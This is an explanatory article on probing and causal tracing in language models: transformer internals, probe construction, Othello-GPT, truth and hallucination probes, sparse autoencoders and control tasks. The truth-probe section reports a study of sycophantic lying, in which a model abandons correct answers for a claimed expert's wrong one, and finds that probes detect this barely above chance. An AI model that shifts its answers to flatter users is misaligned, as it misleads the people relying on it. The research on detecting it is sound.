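# Probing and Causal Tracing in Language Models, and Their Use in Explaining Educational Models

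## What is inside a language model that can be probed?

Probing and causal tracing are methods from interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind some automated essay scorers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of steps, and converts the result into a prediction. The numbers result from training and have no labels showing what they represent. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from these numbers. Causal tracing changes some of the numbers while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Researchers have begun to apply both methods to models that grade essays, anticipate students' errors and estimate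 what a student knows.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "decoder-only" transformer as the standard design of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent ones. This kind of transformer works from left to right and predicts the next piece of text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the transformer's computation as a series of additions to a running vector. The short prompt "Madrid is the capital of" is enough to show how this works.

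The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually splits rare words into pieces. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of "Dursley", which becomes "Durs" and "ley". Suppose each of the five words in the Madrid prompt is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. Every vector in the table has the same length, which is 2,880 numbers for both of the open models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The vector for "capital" is the same at this point whether the sentence is about cities or money, because the model takes context into account only in later steps.

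The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads (64 per layer in the gpt-oss models), and each head computes, for the current token, a weight for that token and every token before it. The weights add up to one and depend on how well a "query" vector, computed from the current token, matches a "key" vector computed from each of these tokens. The head transforms the tokens' vectors with a learned matrix, sums them according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. At "of", a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "Madrid" and 0.2 on "capital", and the vector at "of" then contains information about Madrid. The vector at "Madrid" receives nothing from "capital", because "capital" comes later.

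The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the nonlinear function's outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, connect these blocks with recalling facts, such as which country Madrid belongs to. Newer models often vary the design. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 128 alternative feed-forward "experts" in each layer, and a router selects four of them for each token.

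Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.) By this formula, the vector at any layer is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation or a latent representation. Most probes take hidden states as input. With five tokens, 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers, the Madrid prompt produces 120 hidden states, or 345,600 numbers in total. Anyone who trains a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a token first.

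After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "Spain", "the" and "Castile", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. To write more than one token, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs again. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) presents a browser tool that runs GPT-2, a small model, and displays these steps for any text the user types.

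To grade essays, a language model can write the score as a token, or its developers can replace the unembedding matrix with a small output layer that produces a score directly. Much of the probing literature is about BERT, an older, related model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. BERT has the same kind of layers and hidden states.

### Directions, and why single neurons are the wrong place to look

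A hidden state of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, which researchers call activation space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the dot product of a hidden state with the direction measures how far the state extends along it. In a three-dimensional example, the direction for "positive sentiment" might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The hidden state (2, −1, 4) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, while the state (4, 7, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Ranking the two states by their first number alone would reverse their order, because that number is higher in the second state.

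Directions of this kind occur in practice. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known 2013 result on word vectors, the forerunners of today's embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the difference to the vector for "France" gives a result close to "Paris", so the difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that models encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or depend on nonlinear combinations of features.

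Most neurons in a language model respond to several apparently unrelated things, and a single property usually spreads over many neurons. Few neurons resemble the cell neuroscientists once discussed, which would fire only for one's grandmother. Part of the reason is that no operation in the residual stream treats its individual numbers separately. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same outputs, so nothing ties a property to a particular number. Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function does act on each number separately, which gives more reason to expect a single neuron to have its own meaning, but often it does not.

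Lack of room may be another reason. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but Davies and Khakzar note that the number that fit grows exponentially with *d* if the directions may overlap slightly. A model could therefore encode far more features than it has dimensions, though the features would interfere with one another to some extent. This is the superposition hypothesis. It remains unproven for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to unrelated concepts even though there was room to give each feature its own neuron. Whatever the cause, researchers usually train a probe on the whole hidden state and find the direction through training.

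### Decodable, used, and the reason for one grade

A researcher might want to know whether a model that scores school essays from 1 to 6 takes account of evidence, meaning whether the student cites the assigned reading. The researcher could be testing any of three claims, and each needs its own experiment.

The weakest claim is that evidence is *decodable*, meaning that the hidden states predict it better than suitable baselines and controls do. For example, suppose teachers mark 2,000 essays for whether they cite the reading. The researcher runs the grader on all of them, saves the hidden state at the last token in layer 12, and trains a probe on 1,500 of these states. On the other 500, the probe is right 90% of the time, while always guessing the more common label would be right 60% of the time. If the result survives further controls, evidence is decodable, but none of these steps uses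 the scores the grader gives the essays.

To claim that a grading model *uses* information about evidence, a researcher has to interfere with the model. One way is to remove that information from the hidden states, run the remaining layers, and compare the new scores with the old. If scores for essays with evidence drop by, say, 0.8 points on average, while random changes of the same size to the hidden states have almost no effect, that is good support for use. If the scores stay the same, the later layers may not use what the probe found, because the residual stream can carry information from earlier steps that no later step uses. For example, essays that cite a text tend to contain quotation marks, and a general language model keeps track of quotation marks whether or not a grade depends on them. Unchanged scores would still not rule out use, because the grader might hold the same information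 in a second place that the researcher didn't alter.

Information that a probe can decode from a model does not always have much influence on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models on relations between terms and the broader categories they fall under. In two Llama models, the relations were both fairly decodable and fairly influential. In Qwen3 14B, they were often reasonably decodable, but the directions used to decode them only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that produced the model's answers. Features chosen by both their match and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times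 as often as those chosen by match alone.

The final claim, that evidence *explains this particular score*, is the one a student cares about. Suppose Maya's essay received a 3. The average drop of 0.8 points was measured across many essays and may not hold for hers. She may have cited the reading well but written only ninety words, so that her score stays at 3 when the information about evidence is removed. For a classmate's essay, removing that information might lower the score from 4 to 3, but removing information about paragraph structure might do the same. Evidence would then have contributed to the classmate's score, but it would be wrong to call it *the* reason. Davies and Khakzar note that interventions in general can establish that a feature contributes to an output but leave open whether other features contribute just as strongly. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish studies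 that look across a whole dataset for the parts of a model behind a capability from studies that trace the computation for one input.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding, under which a model represents a property for a given task only if it uses the information in performing that task. By that standard, a grader whose later layers ignore evidence does not represent it, even if a probe can detect it with 90% accuracy. Many probing papers say a model "represents" or "encodes" a property when they have shown only that the property is decodable, so it helps to check which experiment supports the claim.

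### Two reference works

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) is a short critical review that gives the standard notation for probing and the standard list of its problems. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is a method paper with experiments on BERT, though it sometimes appears on lists of surveys. Its method tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model then predicts words.

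Elazar and colleagues treat ordinary probing as a preliminary check, arguing that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to predict above chance. This seems too strong, because a linear probe can miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly. Barez and colleagues, who include Elazar, now advise against concluding from a low score that a property is absent.

Belinkov's symbols fit the essay grader as follows.

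| Symbol | Meaning | In the essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| x | input | the essay |
| f | original model, which maps x to an output ŷ | the grader, with ŷ the score |
| f_l(x) | hidden state of f at layer l | the 2,880 numbers at layer 12 |
| z | property of interest | whether the essay cites the reading |
| g | probe, which maps f_l(x) to a prediction of z | the researcher's classifier |
| D_O, D_P | original dataset and probing dataset | essays with scores; essays with the teachers' marks for evidence |

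A probing experiment produces a performance figure, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). A different probe or a different set of marked essays can change this figure even when the grader stays the same. The researcher trains g to predict z without using the original output ŷ, so the figure can show that z is decodable but not that the grader uses it.

Belinkov sorts the criticisms of probing into five groups. The first concerns comparisons and controls, since an accuracy of 87.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would reach. The second concerns the choice of probe, because a powerful classifier may learn the property by itself. The third concerns correlation and causation, because a probe may find a property that the model does not use. The fourth concerns datasets, which are imperfect stand-ins for the tasks researchers want to study. The fifth is that researchers must name a property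 before they can probe for it, so they may never test the one that matters.

Belinkov concludes that probing supports relative claims better than absolute ones. A probe result of 90% does not justify saying that the grader represents evidence well, because there is no agreed scale for "well". But if the same kind of probe, trained on the same essays, reaches 70% at layer 3 and 90% at layer 12, the researcher can reasonably say that evidence is easier to extract at layer 12. An intervention is needed to test whether the grader uses that information there.

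## How is a probe built, and what have probes found?

### Building a probe, step by step

To build a probe, a researcher needs examples labeled for a property. For the essay grader, the property is whether an essay cites the assigned reading, and the labels are the teachers' marks. The researcher then chooses which token's hidden state to use. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compares probing methods on 113 datasets, therefore uses the last token in its main experiments. For a property of one word, such as its part of speech, researchers usually use the state at that word. Some studies average the states of several tokens.

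Next, the researcher runs the model over all the examples and caches, or saves, the hidden states from every layer. The model doesn't change from this point on. The probe's only input is the saved vectors, and a simple probe trains quickly, so the researcher can easily train one for each layer.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

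p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

Here p is the probability that the essay cites the reading, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training looks for the weights that minimise

loss = −Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ‖**w**‖²

where z is 1 for essays that cite the reading and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over the training essays. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, the regularisation penalty, makes large weights costly. It matters because a probe with 2,880 weights and only 1,500 training essays can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless.

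Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Essay A cites the reading and has the state (2, 1), while essay B does not and has the state (−1, 2). Training starts with weights of (0, 0) and b = 0, so the probe gives each essay a 50% probability of citing the reading. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One step with a step size of 1 changes them to (1.5, −0.5) and leaves b at 0. Essay A now scores 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, a probability of 92%, and essay B scores −2.5, or 8%. Doubling the weights to (3, −1) would fit the two essays better, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. But if λ is 0.1, doubling them would also raise the penalty from 0.25 to 1 and the total loss from 0.41 to 1.01, so training settles on much smaller weights.

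The researcher judges the probe on an essay kept out of training. If essay C has the state (1, 4), it scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a 38% probability that it contains a citation. The probe therefore predicts no citation, which is wrong if the teachers found one.

In practice, the researcher holds out two sets of data, a validation set for choosing λ and the layer and a test set for measuring the final result. Choosing the best of 24 layers by its test score would make the probe look better than it is, since some layers do well by luck. The score is often accuracy or AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating the procedure for every layer and plotting the scores shows where in the model the property is easiest to extract.

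### From word vectors to syntax trees

Belinkov traces probing back to Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015), who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed the hidden states of a neural translation system instead of fixed word vectors. Some older translation systems had grammar built in, and Shi and colleagues wanted to know how much of it a neural network had learned without being given any.

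The word "probe" comes from work on image models in the same year. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that classes became easier to separate with a linear probe at each deeper layer. They attribute this to an indirect effect of training, which requires the last layer to separate the classes. Training sets no such requirement for properties that a language model never has to output, and many linguistic properties are easiest to read in the middle layers. By 2018 several groups, including Conneau and colleagues, were using probes to test which simple properties of a sentence, such as tense, they could recover from the vector for the whole sentence.

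A label for each word leaves out how the words fit together. Linguists draw this as a dependency tree, in which a line joins each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys on the table vanished", a line joins "keys" directly to "vanished", although three words stand between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain such trees. Their structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that for every pair of words i and j

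‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of lines on the path from word i to word j

After multiplication by B, "keys" and "vanished" should be close together, while "table" and "vanished" should be further apart, even though they are neighbours in the sentence. The predicted tree is the shortest set of connections that links all the words. For BERT, about 80% of the predicted connections were correct, compared with about 60% for vectors that got their context from a layer with random weights. Because B is the same for every sentence, the result suggests that BERT encodes syntactic distance in a consistent way. It does not show whether BERT needs the trees to predict words.

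### Othello-GPT

That question is hard to settle for natural language because nobody knows exactly what a model has to keep track of. It is simpler for a board game such as Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

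Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

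They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not far below the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at the seventh layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

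A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels, marking each occupied square as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were "black" and "white".

The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can read. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the hidden state has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read either value but not their product, because no straight line separates the black cases, where (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), from the white cases, where it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A nonlinear probe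 can compute the product. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the model's task, because the rules are the same for both players and a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

Some of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier, without a language model, on who had placed each disc and when, and it got about 80% of squares right. That is better than the linear probe for black and white, so we can learn little about the model from that probe's score. The "mine" and "yours" probe does far better than the classifier, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain the effect of the flips.

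Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the board information in its hidden state by changing that state. They took a position, chose one square, and adjusted the hidden state until the nonlinear probe's output for that square switched to the opposite colour. They used gradient descent, as in training the probe, but kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the hidden state. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the legal moves are C3, D6 and F4 and the model's top three are C3, D6 and E2, that counts as two errors, because F4 is missing and E2 is illegal.

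When scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have been reproducing positions from training. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them even more, from 2.73 to 0.02.

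Both teams had to edit several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer in an example game, the next layer changed it back, because later layers still had access to unedited information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some effect, but that a model may build and use its representation of the board over several layers. In that case, a probe can read the board from one layer even though editing that layer alone is not enough to control it.

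The intervention is strong evidence that this model uses its representation of the board, though that representation doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, so the model seems to use both.

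It is less clear how far the result generalises. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they all learned similar features of the board. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues that casts doubt on a version Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games. That model can allow a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, and replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal sequences that would lead board-game models to predict an illegal move. The board the probe recovered was often more accurate than the model's move, which suggests the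 probed board had only a weak influence on the prediction. The Othello result therefore needs checking again for each new model, even when the probe's accuracy is high.

### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a similar hidden world with a different aim. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on short programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example contained the first grid, the last grid and the 6 to 10 actions that led from one to the other, but not the grids in between. They then trained probes to recover those missing grids from the model's hidden states, including the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock.

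Jin and Rinard wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the language model and how much from the probe's own training. They invented an alternative world in which the actions have different meanings, so that "turn right", for example, turns the robot left. They labelled the same programs according to the alternative rules and trained a second probe on the same hidden states. The alternative world is exactly as complicated as the real one, so a probe whose accuracy comes only from its own training should learn either set of labels equally well. If the real labels are easier to learn, the extra accuracy must come from what the language model learned about the real rules. Jin and Rinard prove this under stated conditions and call the difference in accuracy the mediated measurement.

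Subtracting the scores for the alternative world reversed which states the model seemed to represent better. Before the subtraction, a probe with one hidden layer was right about 52% of the time on states that the training data left open, such as those after only a few actions. It was right about 48% of the time on states that the data determined, because grids at that stage had appeared as final grids. After the subtraction, the probe's advantage was about 4 points on the open states and about 12 on the determined ones. All the mediated measurements were positive by the end of training, including those for probes trained on one group of states and tested on the other.

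This supports the claim that the model learned something about the intermediate grids. Unlike the Othello studies, this one did not edit hidden states, so it leaves open whether the model uses what it learned about the grids to write programs. The method also needs a believable alternative world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference between the two probes could not be distinguished from noise, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original. Such an alternative may not exist for ordinary language, which Jin and Rinard illustrate by asking what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

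### Probes for truth and hallucination

Much recent work on probes is about detecting when a language model's output is false. Such a probe could be useful in practice because it takes little compute to run and doesn't depend on the model to flag its own mistakes.

Probes can perform almost perfectly on data similar to their training data. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Linear probes on a single layer reached AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 on held-out examples, and nonlinear probes were rarely more than 0.01 better. The best layers were around the middle in Llama and Mistral and somewhat later in Qwen.

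Results on new kinds of data vary much more. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on, and a probe trained on one type also worked well on the others. But on sycophantic lying, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, barely better than chance. To collect examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie.

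A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. So the hidden states did contain a direction common to the different kinds of falsehood, but training a probe on one kind didn't find it. A lie detector may therefore miss a kind of lie it wasn't trained on, even if the hidden states contain the information needed to detect it.

That common direction was of little use for changing the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a smaller Llama model's computation while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while the common direction, which had worked best for detecting falsehood across domains, made it slightly less likely. These effects changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

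Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, investigated why probes transfer badly. If wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe can learn length instead of correctness and then fail on a dataset where the pattern is different. They added either "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Answers of every kind, long or short, then appeared equally often under both labels, so the probe could not predict the label from length alone. The table gives the AUROC of nonlinear probes trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the new labels first and ordinary correct/incorrect labels second.

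| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA for two of the models, but the new labels did better in five of the six tests on other datasets. This fits the idea that ordinary probes learn shortcuts, but it isn't conclusive because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. The new probes transfer better, but their AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 is too low to rely on for a single answer.

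Bhandari and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, which conflicts with Aiersilan's result. The different labels may partly explain this, since a probe that reads the added word has to combine it with the answer's correctness, much as a probe for black discs has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried another improvement, adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. In Qwen3 models, this raised scores within a dataset, but transfer to very different datasets remained difficult.

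Probes sometimes transfer well to new datasets, which can be better evidence than a high score on one dataset. Garg reanalysed a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording of the number comparisons scored 49% on the translations, so the probes must have found something other than wording. These results all come from open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models may differ.

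### Can sparse autoencoders find the property first?

In every study so far, the researchers chose a property and then looked for it. This approach can miss a simpler description, as it did when Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs, a natural choice for a human player.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that looks for features without labels. It turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

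‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

where **ĥ** is the rebuilt state and the aᵢ are the latents. The second term pushes most latents to zero, so that only a few are active for any one token. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and try to give it a name, such as "mentions of living rooms". If the superposition hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder might separate features that share the same neurons.

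Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these latents make better probes. Working mainly with Gemma-2-9B, they compared logistic regression on a few selected latents with five ordinary methods applied directly to the hidden states. For each dataset they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the latent probes included. With plenty of data, they chose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. Latent probes had no consistent advantage when data were scarce, one label was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression on the hidden states when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

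The latents did help explain some of these failures. In a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected latents responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Removing irrelevant latents slightly improved that probe on the changed texts. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover flaws in datasets.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that such tests measure the wrong thing, because they use concepts known in advance, while the advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can suggest concepts nobody has named. This is a fair objection to treating the results on the 113 datasets as evidence about discovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that studies reporting better classification results don't necessarily contradict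 Kantamneni and colleagues, because they use different tokens, classifiers and baselines. It also notes that much of the apparent advantage from combining latents over several tokens disappeared once ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

Othello-GPT can be used to test methods for discovering features, because the features of the board are known. Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 such features. Cao and colleagues had some success with a different task, detecting illegal moves without labels. Their detector measures how much the hidden state changes from one move to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the hidden states themselves and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight sparse autoencoders.

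One problem may be that a sparse autoencoder computes its latents in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes, sparse autoencoders and sparse coding on artificial data with more concepts than dimensions, using combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. The probes and autoencoders failed, but sparse coding, which runs a separate search for the few features active in each input, recovered the concepts. In real language models the true concepts are unknown, so it is harder to tell whether the search has succeeded.

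Sparse autoencoders therefore only partly solve the problem of choosing a property. Applying one to an essay grader might reveal a latent that is active on long quotations, a property the researcher had never considered. The researcher would still have to work out what the latent responds to, label some essays for that property, and test whether it affects the score.

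## When does a high probe score count as evidence?

Whether the score of 87.8 in Belinkov's example is high depends on what else could produce it, and each alternative explanation needs its own check. If 85% of the examples have the same label, a probe can score 85 by always predicting that label, without using the hidden states. A powerful probe may also learn much of the task by itself, and a carelessly built test set may contain examples from the probe's training data.

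### What to compare the score with

The easiest baseline to beat is the majority class, which was right for 60% of the essays in the earlier example. A harder baseline replaces the hidden states with static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. A probe trained on these vectors shows how well the words alone predict the label. They predict part of speech well, because most words are nearly always the same part of speech. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) looked up the labels that words had in the training data, and this gave the right answer for 86% of English test words. An English part-of-speech probe that scored 87.8% would be less than two points better than this lookup.

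Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on the words and their order, so a probe can often do well on them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of static word vectors. A linear probe correctly identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words from the first recurrent layer and 96.6% from the second. The probe still scored 96.3% when an untrained network replaced the recurrent layers. The second layer's 96.6% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo learned anything about parts of speech from context.

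It is also useful to compare a probe's score with an upper bound. Belinkov lists three kinds: human performance, the best published result, and the score of a model trained to predict the property directly from the text. If two teachers agree on only 89% of essays about whether the student cites the reading, the probe's 87.8% is close to the best one can expect. But if a model trained directly on the text reaches 99%, the probe misses much of what can be predicted from the text.

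For properties of a whole text, the most important baseline is often a simple classifier that reads the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell after a cutoff date, but text features alone reached 94.0% to 95.2% because the year mentioned in the question nearly determines the answer. The paper also tested a more interesting property, whether the model's answer would be correct. There, the hidden states added 2.4 points to the best baseline over all items, and the probe was 2.5 points worse on one group of obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise.

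Similar results cast some doubt on the probes for truth and hallucination in the previous section. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when a model wrote its own answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline that combined several signals from the output. The hidden states still helped on multiple-choice questions but added little on another task, where the baseline was already good. Leaving signals out of the baseline could make the hidden states look more useful while making the whole detector worse. The paper therefore recommends reporting the scores of the baseline, the probe, and both together, along with the gain from adding the hidden states.

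Probes can pass this kind of test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time on the aspect the wording was meant to disguise. Three text classifiers, which used word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings, were right about 62% of the time. A stronger text classifier might close some of that gap, but the probes were clearly using more than word counts.

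### Control tasks

Unlike these baselines, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks directly measure how much the probe can learn by itself. In these tasks, the probe has to learn labels that the researchers made up, so the language model cannot have learned them already.

For parts of speech, they gave each distinct word in the data one of 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones. If "cat" drew "verb", they labelled every "cat" in the training and test data as a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise its tag.

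Control-task selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang got these results on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

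The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity means that the probe could have learned much of the tagging task without relying on information about parts of speech in ELMo, though ELMo may still contain that information. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced accuracy very little and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly didn't improve selectivity.

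The choice of probe was less clear for a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on. A nonlinear probe was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% on the random one, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but was only 89.0% accurate on the real task. Its accuracy may have been lower partly because it could not extract some of the information about syntax.

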